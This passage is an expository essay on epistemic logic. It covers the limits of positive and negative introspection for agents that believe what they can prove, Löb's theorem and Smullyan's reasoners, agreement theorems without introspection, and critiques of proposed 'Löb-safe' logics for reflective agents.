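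Negative introspection is different because when there is no proof, there is nothing to check. Suppose T proves ¬Prov(φ) whenever it does not prove φ. A program D could then find out whether T proves φ by listing T's theorems until φ or ¬Prov(φ) appeared. One of them would have to appear, and they could not both be theorems, because if T proved φ it would also prove Prov(φ), and T is consistent. So D would always halt with the right answer.

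No such program exists. If it did, we could use it to write another program, P, which takes the text of any program x and asks D whether T proves "x, when run on its own text, outputs 1". P outputs 0 if D answers yes, and 1 if D answers no. Now run P on its own text:

- If D answers yes, P outputs 0. T can verify this finite run, so it proves that P does not output 1. But since D is always right, T also proves that P outputs 1, and T is inconsistent.
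- If D answers no, P outputs 1. T can verify this run too, so it proves the very sentence that D classified as unprovable.

So there is at least one sentence that the agent neither believes nor believes that it does not believe. In *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*, Harvey Lederman presents this result as a dilemma for theories of rationality. Plausibly, a program could list the sentences a rational agent is certain of, and such an agent could be certain of the theorems of arithmetic. But an agent that meets both conditions and also has negative introspection is certain of a contradiction.

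A second argument shows that negative introspection fails for every sentence the agent does not believe. Let φ be any sentence at all:

1. ⊥ → φ (a tautology)
2. Prov(⊥ → φ) (since T proves line 1)
3. Prov(⊥) → Prov(φ) (distribution, which T proves for Prov)
4. ¬Prov(φ) → ¬Prov(⊥) (propositional logic)

T proves line 4. If it also proved ¬Prov(φ), it would prove ¬Prov(⊥), the statement that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a special case of Löb's theorem, no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. So T does not prove ¬Prov(φ) for any φ.

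There is therefore no sentence that the agent believes it does not believe. It does not believe that 0 = 1, but if asked whether it does, it can never answer no, however long it searches its theorems. Adding "T is consistent" to its axioms would let it answer the question about T. But its beliefs would then be the theorems of the enlarged theory, and it could not prove that any sentence is unprovable in that theory. A KD45 agent, by contrast, believes that it does not believe a contradiction, because consistency is an axiom of KD45 and necessitation applies to axioms.

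Economists came across these limits when they began to model the players of a game as computer programs. In *Algorithmic knowledge and game theory*, Binmore and Shin (1992) ask what players know about the results of each other's reasoning. Game theorists traditionally assume that a rational player can replicate an opponent's reasoning. If the players are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, a player can run the opponent's program and will eventually see any conclusion the opponent reaches. But if a conclusion has not appeared yet, the player may have no way to tell whether it ever will.

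Hyun Song Shin took the analysis further with Timothy Williamson in 1994. Bacharach and Mongin (1994), in *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory*, summarise their model, in which a machine starts with some facts about the world and some logic and arithmetic. Its knowledge is the set of sentences generated from these by deduction, together with sentences about what it can prove. Shin and Williamson conclude that S4 is the logic of such a machine's knowledge, and that the machine cannot have negative introspection. The usual model in game theory, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1976, corresponds to S5. (S4 also has the machine know that whatever it knows is true. Löb's theorem rules this out if K is the machine's own provability predicate, so a K that obeys all of S4 has to be something else.)

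Dekel and Gul report in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that the economists Luca Anderlini, Ken Binmore and David Canning each modelled players as machines, obtained impossibility results related to Gödel's, and concluded that rationality is a problematic assumption. The arguments above show only that S5 is the wrong logic for an agent that believes whatever it can prove. Such an agent could still choose sensibly among its options.

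### Procedures that always stop

Both arguments concern an agent whose search for a proof may never end. Suppose instead that an agent believes φ exactly when it finds a proof of φ within a million steps. Then a negative answer also comes from a finite run, which can be verified in arithmetic. The agent can have both kinds of introspection if it handles questions about its own beliefs separately. When asked whether it believes φ, it runs its usual procedure on φ, then accepts Bφ if the result is yes and ¬Bφ if the result is no. When asked whether it believes that it believes φ, it applies the same method to Bφ.

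If the search for a proof of φ uses all the million steps available, the agent has no time left to report the result as an answer about Bφ. It therefore has to allow more time for Bφ than for φ, and more again for each further layer of belief, such as BBφ.

The larger drawback is that the agent does not believe everything that follows from its beliefs. The argument with P shows that no program can decide what follows from a consistent theory with enough arithmetic to verify finite runs. So if a procedure always halts, and the sentences it accepts are consistent and include that much arithmetic, those sentences cannot be closed under deduction. The agent might find a proof of φ in 900,000 steps and a proof of φ → ψ in another 900,000, and still run out of time on ψ. It then correctly reports that it does not believe ψ, although ψ follows from two things it does believe.

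An agent can keep both closure and negative introspection by doing without arithmetic. If its language contains only a few basic sentences and the words "and", "or" and "not", it can work out everything that follows from its information with truth tables, which always finish. However, it can't represent its own proofs as numbers and reason about them. A consistent agent whose beliefs a program can list has to give up closure, arithmetic or negative introspection.

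Halpern and colleagues allow an agent's algorithm to answer "Yes", "No" or "?", where "?" means that the algorithm could not work out whether the agent knows the sentence. An algorithm can easily avoid mistakes about what the agent knows by always answering "?".

### Not knowing that one knows nothing

There is also a much simpler obstacle to negative introspection, which involves no arithmetic and no computation. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, represents events as sets of possible states of the world, as economists usually do. Ω is the set of all states, and for any event E, KE is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has occurred. Rathke makes two assumptions:

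- Truth: KE is contained in E, so the agent knows only what is true.
- Monotonicity: if E is contained in F, then KE is contained in KF, so the agent knows whatever follows from something it knows.

Rathke does not assume necessitation, the condition that the agent knows the trivial event Ω in every state (KΩ = Ω). The event ¬KΩ is the set of states in which the agent does not know Ω. By truth, K¬KΩ is contained in ¬KΩ. By monotonicity, K¬KΩ is also contained in KΩ, because ¬KΩ is contained in Ω. No state is in both KΩ and ¬KΩ, so K¬KΩ is empty, which means there is no state in which the agent knows that it does not know Ω.

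Rathke takes this to mean that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. The proof is correct, but this interpretation seems wrong. By monotonicity, an agent who knows any event also knows Ω. So ¬KΩ contains only states in which the agent knows nothing, and the theorem is that an agent never knows that she knows nothing. For example, someone in a dreamless sleep doesn't know that she is in one. When she is awake, she knows Ω and can know that she knows it. She may also know that she doesn't know everything in the usual sense, like Zoe, who knows that she can't tell whether there is a dog in her yard.

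Rathke also considers an agent that learns something new. It can then know that it previously lacked knowledge of Ω, but it still cannot know this about its present self. In the same way, the sleeper can work out after waking that she was asleep.

It follows from the theorem that, given truth and monotonicity, negative introspection implies necessitation. Negative introspection requires ¬KΩ to be contained in K¬KΩ, which is empty, so ¬KΩ must also be empty. To allow for states in which an agent has not recognised even the most trivial truth, a theorist must give up either negative introspection or monotonicity. A bounded agent whose knowledge is not monotonic could consistently note that it has not yet worked out whether "p or not p" is true.

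### Limited discrimination

The arguments so far have not refuted positive introspection. Timothy Williamson's argument against it, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), does not depend on computation. Williamson imagines Mr Magoo judging the height of a distant tree by eye. Mr Magoo's eyesight is not good enough to distinguish heights an inch apart, and he knows this. In particular, for every whole number i, he knows that if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, then he does not know that it is not i inches tall.

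Suppose that the tree is 666 inches tall. Mr Magoo can see that it is not 0 inches tall, and the argument continues as follows:

1. He knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. He knows that he knows this (positive introspection).
3. He knows that if the tree is 1 inch tall, he does not know that it is not 0 inches tall (his knowledge of his eyesight).
4. He knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall (closure, from lines 2 and 3).

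By repeating these steps, Mr Magoo comes to know that the tree is not 2 inches tall, not 3 inches tall, and eventually not 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. Williamson concludes that positive introspection fails at some step. One could blame closure instead, since hardly anyone would repeat the steps hundreds of times. But it would be odd if Mr Magoo's ignorance of the tree's height depended on how long he had thought about it, since more computing power would not improve his eyesight.

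Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco have defended positive introspection by questioning the premise about eyesight. On the kind of account they consider, an agent knows what its internal state indicates under normal conditions. Suppose a thermometer shows 20 degrees, and its readings are normally within one degree of the truth. On this account, the thermometer knows that the temperature is between 19 and 21. If the temperature is actually 21, the thermometer knows that the temperature is not 22, although 22 is only one degree away, because under normal conditions it would not show 20 at 22 degrees. So the premise is false when the error is as large as it normally gets. Positive introspection still holds, because what the thermometer knows depends only on its reading. This is the observer's account of the float switch, restricted to normal situations.

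On this account, positive introspection holds but negative introspection still fails, as with the agent that believes whatever it can prove. If the thermometer is broken and shows 20 when the temperature is 25, it does not know that the temperature is at most 21, since that is false. But its state is the same as in a normal situation where it does know this, so it does not know that it doesn't know.

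Williamson would answer that people cannot discriminate perfectly between their own internal states either. Someone who feels cold at dawn and gradually warms up cannot tell exactly when she stops feeling cold. This is more convincing for people than for a program that stores a reading as a whole number, because the program can compare two stored numbers exactly. But if there is no sharp line between normal and abnormal errors, the program in a borderline case may still know something without being able to tell that conditions are normal enough for knowledge.

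Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow give a different defence of positive introspection in *Transparency and the KK Principle* (2018). They start from the idea that we learn our attitudes to a claim by thinking about the claim itself. If someone asks whether I know that the shop is open, I think about the shop and its opening hours rather than searching my mind for the knowledge. The procedure that answers questions about Bφ by running on φ works the same way. This supports positive introspection more than negative introspection. Someone who thinks about φ and concludes that it is true can then conclude that she knows it, but if her thinking about φ never ends, she may never be able to conclude that she doesn't know it.

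### Agreement without introspection

Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 shows how much can depend on these axioms. Suppose Ann and Ben have a common prior, which means that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private information. Each then learns something different. If their new probabilities for an event A are common knowledge, so that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then those probabilities must be equal, even though Ann and Ben may not know each other's evidence.

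Dekel and Gul identify the main step of the proof. In the standard S5 model, Ann's information divides the possible states into groups that do not overlap. Let M be the smallest set of states that Ann and Ben commonly know to contain the actual one. M consists of whole groups of Ann's, and her probability for A is the same number p in each of them because it is common knowledge. Since A has probability p within each of these separate groups, its prior probability given M is also p. The same reasoning applies to Ben's groups and his probability q. There is only one prior probability of A given M, so p equals q.

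The proof relies on the groups not overlapping, which both kinds of introspection help to guarantee. Lederman examines what happens without them. Suppose there are three equally likely states. In state 1 Ben considers states 1 and 2 possible, in state 2 he considers only state 2 possible, and in state 3 he considers states 2 and 3 possible. Ben has positive but not negative introspection. In state 1 he doesn't know that the state is 2, but he doesn't know that he doesn't know this, because he considers state 2 possible and in state 2 he would know it.

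Ben's sets overlap in state 2, but if we add the set {1, 2} to the set {2, 3} and subtract {2}, we count each state exactly once. So if Ben assigns probability q to A in each of the three states, the prior probability of A given {1, 2, 3} is also q, and the proof still works. Earlier work by Michael Bacharach and Dov Samet showed that the agreement theorem holds in every model with finitely many states in which the agents have factivity and positive introspection. Samet also showed that these two properties are not enough when there are infinitely many states.

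Without positive introspection, the theorem can fail even in a small model. The next example is the core of a larger one in Lederman's chapter. In it, Ben has no private information, and the event A is that the state is 1 or 3.

| Actual state | States Ann considers possible | Ann's probability for A | States Ben considers possible | Ben's probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 |
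| 2 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 |

Ann's probability is 1/2 in every state and Ben's is 2/3 in every state, so both probabilities are common knowledge. In state 3, Ann knows that the state is not 1, but she does not know that she knows it, because she considers state 2 possible and in state 2 she would not know it. Her two sets overlap in state 2, and this time we cannot subtract the overlap because Ann never has the information {2}. If Williamson is right that people's knowledge often has this pattern, people with a common prior can agree to disagree.

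Lederman uses the larger example as a counterexample to a theorem that John Geanakoplos stated in 1989. Geanakoplos allowed the correction to use sets of states that Ann considers possible only when the actual state is outside M. Lederman allows only the sets she might have when the actual state is in the event in question, and he calls the resulting condition local balancedness. He uses it to prove an agreement theorem that assumes neither kind of introspection and holds even if the agents' beliefs are false.

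Other results need more introspection than the agreement theorem does. Suppose Ben has the same information as before, with {2} as one of his sets, while Ann knows the state exactly. She plays "up" in states 1 and 3 and "down" in state 2. Ben chooses between "left", which pays him 3 if Ann plays down, and "right", which pays him 2 if she plays up. Otherwise he gets nothing. In state 1, Ben thinks that states 1 and 2 are equally likely, so he expects 1.5 from left and 1 from right. His expected payoffs are the same in state 3, and in state 2 he knows that Ann plays down, so left is better there too. Ben therefore always plays left, and Ann has no reason to change because up and down pay her the same amount when he does. Ben gets 1 on average, but he would get 4/3 if he always played right.

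Ben maximises his expected payoff in every state, yet he does worse than he would by ignoring his information altogether. His mistake is to draw no conclusion from his own ignorance. If the state were 2, he would know it, so he could rule out state 2 by noticing that he does not know it. His play is not a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which nobody can gain by replacing one of their actions with another wherever it occurs. Aumann showed in 1987 that, under the usual introspection assumptions, players reach such an equilibrium if they have a common prior and commonly know the game and each other's rationality.

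One common explanation of how a rational agent could be in Ben's position is that people can be unaware of some possibilities. Dekel and Gul discuss an example from Geanakoplos in which a scientist has never heard of gamma rays, whose presence would show that the ozone layer is disintegrating. If the rays appear, she discovers them and draws the right conclusion, but she cannot conclude anything from their absence. Dekel and Gul argue that this is an ordinary S5 model with a mistaken prior, because the scientist behaves as if the ozone layer might be disintegrating without producing gamma rays. They do not think the example justifies a general theory of agents without negative introspection.

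Lederman gives a different reason, which is that finding out what one believes can take effort. Most people don't know the exact odds at which they would bet on an election, and imagining enough bets to find out may not be worth the effort. He is unsure whether he is certain that there was a banking crisis in 2008 or only extremely confident. If he is certain, he lacks positive introspection, and if he isn't, he lacks negative introspection.

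The argument from computability provides another reason, but it does not apply to Ben as described, because he could quickly check all three states. It would apply if he were watching a program run and state 2 were the state in which it halts. Ben will find out if the program halts, but while it is still running, he cannot conclude from watching it that it will never halt, and there may be no proof that it won't.

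## Self-referential sentences and Löb's theorem

Let s be a sentence equivalent to ¬Bs, "the agent does not believe s". Suppose that the agent believes s if and only if it believes ¬Bs, and that it has both kinds of introspection.

- If the agent believes s, it believes ¬Bs because of the equivalence. By positive introspection it also believes Bs, so its beliefs are inconsistent.
- If the agent does not believe s, it believes ¬Bs by negative introspection. Because of the equivalence, it then believes s after all.

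So an agent with consistent beliefs cannot have both kinds of introspection and also respect the equivalence. The argument requires only that the agent's beliefs be closed under the step from s to ¬Bs and the step back, not that the agent be logically omniscient, so limits on time and memory do not remove the conflict. Philosophers including Tyler Burge and Michael Caie have treated this conflict as a puzzle about what a rational agent should believe.

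The agent in the previous section that searches for a proof for a million steps has consistent beliefs and both kinds of introspection, so it must fail to respect the equivalence. Let s mean that this agent's search finds no proof of s. If the agent proves only truths, the search finds no proof, because finding one would make s false. So s is true and the agent does not believe it. When asked about ¬Bs, the agent runs its search on s, finds no proof, and accepts ¬Bs, so it believes ¬Bs but not s. Making the agent treat any question about s as a question about ¬Bs would not repair this, because the agent answers questions about ¬Bs by asking itself about s, and it would loop forever.

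### Where such sentences come from

An agent can come to accept such an equivalence because of something it hears. In Raymond Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* (1987), a book of logic puzzles, a woman visits an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be "the native is a knight". If she accepts the rules of the island, she believes that k is true exactly when the native's statement is true, so she believes k ↔ ¬Bk.

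The visitor can escape by doubting the rules of the island. Smullyan points out that a mathematical theory does not have this option, because the equivalence can follow from its own axioms. The reason is a result called the diagonal lemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) states for any theory that contains arithmetic. For every property of sentences that the theory can express, there is a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, uses a construction that we can adapt to belief:

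1. A formula with a blank, such as "x is even", becomes a sentence when we fill the blank with a number.
2. Let H(x) be the formula "the agent does not believe the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number x with the number x".
3. H has a code number too. Call it h, and fill the blank in H with h.
4. The resulting sentence, H(h), means that the agent does not believe the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number h with h. But formula number h is H, so that sentence is H(h) itself.

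Filling in a blank is a mechanical operation on code numbers, so a theory with enough arithmetic can prove the last step. An agent that reasons in such a theory and has a predicate for its own beliefs will believe the equivalence no matter what anyone tells it.

### Degrees of self-knowledge

Smullyan classifies reasoners by how much they believe about their own beliefs. The right-hand columns of the table give his results for reasoners that believe k ↔ ¬Bk for some sentence k. A "peculiar" reasoner believes some sentence and also believes that it does not believe that sentence.

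| Type | Requirements | If it also believes that | then it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It believes every tautology, and its beliefs are closed under modus ponens | all its beliefs are true | peculiar |
| 1* | Type 1, and it believes Bp → Bq whenever it believes p → q | it is never peculiar | peculiar |
| 2 | Type 1, and it believes the distribution axiom | all its beliefs are true | peculiar |
| 3 | Type 2, and it has positive introspection | it is never peculiar | inconsistent |
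| 4 | Type 3, and it believes that it has positive introspection (Bp → BBp for every p) | it is consistent | inconsistent |

For the first row, suppose the visitor believes that all her beliefs are true. Then she believes Bk → k. She also believes Bk → ¬k, which follows from k ↔ ¬Bk. So she concludes ¬Bk, and from that k. She now believes that the native is a knight and that she does not believe it. Her beliefs need not be inconsistent, because a type 1 reasoner may not notice that she believes k.

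A much weaker belief, that her own beliefs are consistent (¬B⊥), is enough to make a type 4 reasoner inconsistent. If she believes k, she will believe ¬Bk by the equivalence and Bk by positive introspection. She can work this out in advance, so she believes Bk → B⊥. If she also believes ¬B⊥, she concludes ¬Bk, and therefore k. She then believes Bk as well, so her beliefs are inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, stated for a reasoner. Smullyan warns that it is not a reason to doubt that arithmetic is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a proof within arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent would not have been a reason to believe it.

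A type 4 reasoner believes, by positive introspection, that it meets each requirement for type 4. It therefore already knows what type it is, so no type 5 is needed.

An agent that obeys KD45 is of type 4 and believes that it is consistent. It also believes Bφ → φ for every φ, because in the usual model it believes φ only if φ is true at every world it considers possible. If such an agent believed k ↔ ¬Bk for even one sentence k, its beliefs would be inconsistent.

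### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is about an agent that trusts its beliefs on one particular subject. In Smullyan's version, a type 4 reasoner is thinking of visiting the island to take a cure for his rheumatism. His doctor tells him that the cure is largely psychological, and that if he believes it will work, it will. He trusts the doctor, but he has no reason to think that he ever will believe it. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." Let C be "the cure will work" and k be "the native is a knight". The reasoner comes to believe each of the following lines:

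1. BC → C (from the doctor)
2. k ↔ (Bk → C) (from the native)
3. Bk → B(Bk → C) (from line 2, since he believes that he will believe what follows from k)
4. B(Bk → C) → (BBk → BC) (distribution)
5. Bk → BBk (he believes that he has positive introspection)
6. Bk → BC (from lines 3, 4 and 5)
7. Bk → C (from lines 6 and 1)
8. k (from lines 7 and 2)
9. Bk (positive introspection, since he now believes line 8)
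10. C (from lines 7 and 9)

So he believes that the cure will work, and if the doctor was right, it will.

The derivation does not depend on what C means. Suppose that for every sentence p there is some k such that a type 4 reasoner believes k ↔ (Bk → p). Then whenever it believes Bp → p, it believes p. Theories that contain Peano arithmetic meet the requirements for type 4, with Prov in place of B, and the diagonal lemma provides k. So if such a theory proves Prov(p) → p, it proves p. Martin Löb published this theorem in 1955. (Andrew Critch has since proved a version for proofs of limited length.)

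For example, by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable, it is true" only if it can prove the conjecture, although we might expect it to prove this implication without settling the conjecture. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where p is a contradiction, because Prov(p) → p then means that the theory is consistent.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. A native who says "You will believe that I am a knight" gives the reasoner the belief k ↔ Bk. The reasoner therefore believes Bk → k, and by Löb's theorem believes k. This makes the native's statement true, so the native is a knight, even though his statement resembles "this sentence is true", which could be either true or false. By the same argument, a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable.

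The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Ordinary reasoning about truth seems to prove this sentence, and therefore that Santa Claus exists. The sentence k in Löb's proof replaces "true" with "believed". Because a reasoner can believe a sentence that isn't true, the argument stops at line 7 unless the reasoner already accepts BC → C.

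Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, notes that Smullyan called such agents "modest". They trust particular beliefs that they can prove, but not their beliefs in general. A modest agent believes Bp → p only when it believes p. Bp → p then follows trivially from p, so the agent can believe it without trusting its own beliefs.

Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can trust its own introspection. Suppose a type 4 reasoner believes BBp → Bp for every p, meaning that whenever it believes that it believes p, it does believe p. This has the form required by Löb's theorem, with Bp in place of p, so the reasoner believes Bp for every p. For example, it believes that it believes 0 = 1, so either it is wrong about what it believes or it does believe 0 = 1.

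Bolander similarly concludes that an introspective agent cannot consistently keep believing that its introspection is correct, but he starts from a much stronger assumption. He represents this belief as Bφ ↔ φ for every φ, meaning that the agent takes itself to believe all truths and nothing else. This corresponds to a principle about truth that Alfred Tarski showed to be inconsistent with arithmetic. The argument from Löb's theorem attributes only a belief about introspection to the agent, although it requires the agent to be of type 4. Bolander also points out that the principle is consistent by itself and becomes inconsistent only when the agent accepts certain further sentences, so an agent that has worked well could become inconsistent after learning something new about its surroundings.

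### The logic of provability

Löb's theorem, written B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ, is the main axiom of GL, a logic named after Gödel and Löb. GL's other axioms are the tautologies and distribution, and its rules are modus ponens and necessitation. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL's theorems are exactly the general principles that Peano arithmetic can prove about its own provability predicate.

GL does not need positive introspection as a separate axiom. Let ψ be φ ∧ Bφ. If φ is true, then Bψ → ψ is true, because Bψ implies Bφ, which together with φ gives ψ. By necessitation and distribution, Bφ implies B(Bψ → ψ). By Löb's axiom, this implies Bψ, which implies BBφ.

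In a model of GL, if w leads to v and v leads to u, then w leads to u. Also, no path of arrows goes on forever. No world can have an arrow to itself, since we could follow it forever. Every path therefore ends at a world with no arrows leaving it. At such a world the agent considers no world possible, so every sentence is true at all the worlds it considers possible, and it believes every sentence, including ⊥. Any world where the agent's beliefs are consistent has an arrow to one of these final worlds, so the agent cannot rule out that its beliefs are inconsistent.

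GL contains a self-referential sentence, ¬B⊥, even though B is an operator and there are no code numbers. GL proves ¬B⊥ ↔ ¬B¬B⊥, so "my beliefs are consistent" is equivalent to "I do not believe that my beliefs are consistent". KD45 cannot contain this equivalence, because a KD45 agent has consistent beliefs and believes that they are consistent.

### Do the standard logics fail?

Ahrenbach argues that these results rule out the standard logics as descriptions of human-like agents or advanced artificial ones. The argument has five steps:

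1. Such agents can reason about self-referential sentences, so a logic that describes them has to include those sentences.
2. S4, S5 and KD45 all have distribution, necessitation and positive introspection.
3. With these principles and self-referential sentences, one can derive Löb's theorem for K or B.
4. In S4 and S5, Kφ → φ is an axiom. Necessitation gives K(Kφ → φ), Löb's theorem then gives Kφ, and factivity gives φ. Since φ can be any sentence, the logic proves everything.
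5. In KD45, ¬B⊥ is an axiom, and it is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. Necessitation gives B(B⊥ → ⊥), and Löb's theorem gives B⊥, which contradicts the axiom.

Ahrenbach says a logic "crashes" when it derives Löb's theorem for an operator whose models give every world an outgoing arrow, unlike those of GL, where some worlds have none. Kraus and Lehmann's logic of knowledge and belief also crashes, for both of its operators.

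Steps 2 to 5 are correct, but the contradiction comes from adding a self-referential sentence that S5 and KD45 do not contain. Without that sentence, both logics are consistent, because a single world with an arrow to itself satisfies all their axioms, and a logic with a model cannot prove a contradiction.

No sentence in their models could play that role. Take the float switch from the previous section, which is closed at depths of 3 and 4 metres. The sentence would have to be a condition s on the depth that holds exactly when the switch does not know s. If s holds at both 3 and 4 metres, the switch knows s at both depths, so s must hold at neither. If s fails at either depth, the switch does not know s at either, so s must hold at both. Both cases are contradictory, so no such condition exists. The same argument applies to a KD45 agent and the set of worlds it considers possible.

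Ahrenbach anticipates the reply that the language has no such sentences, and gives two answers. One is that logicians already add self-referential sentences to these logics when they define common knowledge. If C means "it is common knowledge that", then Cφ is equivalent to "φ, and everybody knows Cφ". But this kind of self-reference is harmless. S5 models satisfy the equivalence if Cφ is true at a world whenever φ is true there and at every world reachable from it by following arrows. As Bolander explains, self-reference leads to paradox only when it involves negation or something equivalent. The definition of common knowledge doesn't involve negation, but Bk → p does, because it is equivalent to "not Bk, or p".

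The other answer is that leaving out these sentences makes the logic too weak to describe human-like agents, since people can think about "I do not believe this sentence". This objection matters less to a designer who ascribes knowledge to a machine from outside, as with the float switch, because the designer can use S5 even if the machine can do arithmetic. The objection is stronger when the logic is supposed to describe the sentences an agent itself accepts, including those about its own beliefs. Such an agent needs a way to refer to sentences, and if it can also do arithmetic, the diagonal lemma applies.

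Logicians describe this as a choice between treating knowledge as an operator and treating it as a predicate. An operator such as K attaches to a sentence, whereas a predicate such as Prov applies to the sentence's code number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the operator treatment generally avoids paradox but limits what the language can express.

Richard Montague showed in 1963 how little it takes for the predicate treatment to fail. His theorem formalises the paradox of the knower, which concerns the sentence "nobody knows this sentence". If the sentence were false, somebody would know it, and since only truths can be known, it would be true. So it is true. But we have just proved it, so we know it, and therefore it is false. Montague proved that a theory containing arithmetic is inconsistent if its knowledge predicate satisfies four conditions:

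- Whatever the agent knows is true.
- The agent knows every instance of the previous condition.
- The agent knows the theorems of arithmetic.
- The agent's knowledge is closed under modus ponens.

None of these is an introspection principle. In 1980, Richmond Thomason proved a related result for belief that does require positive introspection. It assumes that the agent believes its beliefs are true, instead of assuming that they are true. The agent then believes every sentence, as we would expect from Löb's theorem.

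### Two logics without positive introspection

Ahrenbach proposes to avoid Löb's theorem by giving up positive introspection, and offers two "Löb-safe" logics. In both, K has distribution, factivity and necessitation, and B has distribution and consistency. The agent believes whatever it knows. Neither operator has positive or negative introspection. Each logic also has one axiom that restricts what the agent can believe:

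- Reasonable Belief, Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ. The agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ.
- Supported Belief, Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ. The agent believes φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ.

Ahrenbach rejects the stronger principle that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes. That principle would bring back positive introspection for belief and make the agent overconfident.

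The logic with Supported Belief has the same theorems as the logic with Reasonable Belief, although he presents it as the weaker of the two. Let μ be "φ, and the agent does not know φ". The agent can't know μ, because it would then know φ and also, by factivity, not know φ. This is a theorem, so by necessitation the agent knows that it does not know μ. By Supported Belief, it does not believe μ. So, as Reasonable Belief requires, it cannot believe both φ and ¬Kφ.

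Neither logic is safe from self-reference. Ahrenbach does not consider Montague's theorem, but its argument applies directly. Suppose we add a sentence s equivalent to "the agent does not know s":

1. s ↔ ¬Ks (the added sentence)
2. Ks → s (factivity)
3. Ks → ¬Ks (from lines 1 and 2)
4. ¬Ks (from line 3)
5. s (from lines 1 and 4)
6. Ks (necessitation, from line 5)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The derivation uses factivity and necessitation, which both of these logics keep, but no form of introspection. So dropping positive introspection is not enough to protect a logic of knowledge from self-referential sentences.

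To show that his logics are safe, Ahrenbach gives a model in which Löb's theorem fails. At one of its worlds, v, the sentence p is false and the only arrow from v leads back to v. The agent does not believe p at v, so Bp → p is true there, and the agent believes it. Since the agent believes Bp → p but not p, Löb's theorem is false at v and therefore does not follow from the axioms alone. On its own, v is also a model of S5 and KD45, so those logics pass the same test. They fail only when we add self-referential sentences, and the new logics fail then too.

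A defender might allow self-referential sentences about belief but not about knowledge, since belief does not have to be true. In these logics that does not help, because of Reasonable Belief. Suppose s is equivalent to ¬Bs:

1. Bs → ¬B¬Ks (Reasonable Belief)
2. ¬B¬Ks → ¬B¬Bs (because the agent believes whatever it knows, and believes that it does)
3. ¬B¬Bs → ¬Bs (because s and ¬Bs are equivalent)
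4. ¬Bs (from lines 1, 2 and 3, since Bs implies its own negation)
5. s (from line 4 and the equivalence)
6. Bs (from line 5, since the agent knows and therefore believes every theorem)

The logic would be consistent without Reasonable Belief if its only self-referential sentences were about belief. Suppose there are two worlds, and at each of them the agent considers only the other one possible. Let s be true at the first world and false at the second. At the first world the agent does not believe s, since s is false at the second, so s and ¬Bs are both true. At the second world the agent believes s, so both are false. The equivalence between s and ¬Bs therefore holds at both worlds, but the agent is always wrong about whether it believes s. At the first world it thinks it believes s, and at the second it thinks it doesn't.

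### Ways out and their prices

One way to avoid the contradiction is to keep all the principles but apply them only to some sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1988 that Montague's principles are consistent if they apply only to translations of sentences from a logic that treats knowledge as an operator. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended this result to a larger class of sentences in 1998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the knowledge predicate can do only what an operator could do under des Rivières and Levesque's restriction.

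Bolander describes another restriction, which Donald Perlis and Solomon Feferman discovered independently for truth. It allows a sentence to refer to itself as long as the truth predicate is never inside a negation. This would seriously limit an introspective agent, because negative introspection is about sentences of the form ¬Bφ. The principles would not apply to Zoe's thought that she does not know whether there is a dog in her yard.

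One can also prevent self-reference by dividing knowledge into levels, so that knowledge at each level concerns only the world and knowledge at lower levels. But this excludes many harmless sentences. In Saul Kripke's example, Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Jones says that most of what Nixon says about Watergate is false. Each statement would have to be at a higher level than the other, although in most circumstances they are not paradoxical. Two agents that form beliefs about all of each other's beliefs on some subject would have the same problem.

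Kripke's theory of truth, published in 1975, lets some sentences be neither true nor false. It first assigns values to sentences that do not mention truth, then uses those values to settle sentences about them, and so on in stages. Paradoxical sentences never receive a value, so "s or not s" is no longer true for every s. Caie makes a similar proposal for belief, on which it can be indeterminate whether a rational agent believes a sentence like s.

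The remaining options keep the sentences and ordinary logic, and change what we assume about the agent.

| Assumption given up | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Closure under the equivalence | The agent can believe ¬Bs without believing s, like the agent with a million steps |
| Negative introspection | The agent can believe neither s nor ¬Bs, like one that believes exactly the theorems of a consistent theory, but if it is of type 4 it cannot believe that it is consistent |
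| Positive introspection | The agent can believe s while believing that it does not; for knowledge, the contradiction remains |
| Consistency | The agent believes both Bs and ¬Bs, and if its beliefs are closed under logic it believes everything |
| Factivity, as an axiom about knowledge | The logic no longer guarantees that what the agent knows is true |
| Necessitation for some theorems | The theorist can prove s, but the agent does not know s |

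Ahrenbach is unwilling to give up factivity, because nearly all philosophers have held that only truths can be known. Logics for machines that know their own program keep factivity by restricting necessitation. Such a machine can fail to know a sentence that its designer can prove about it.

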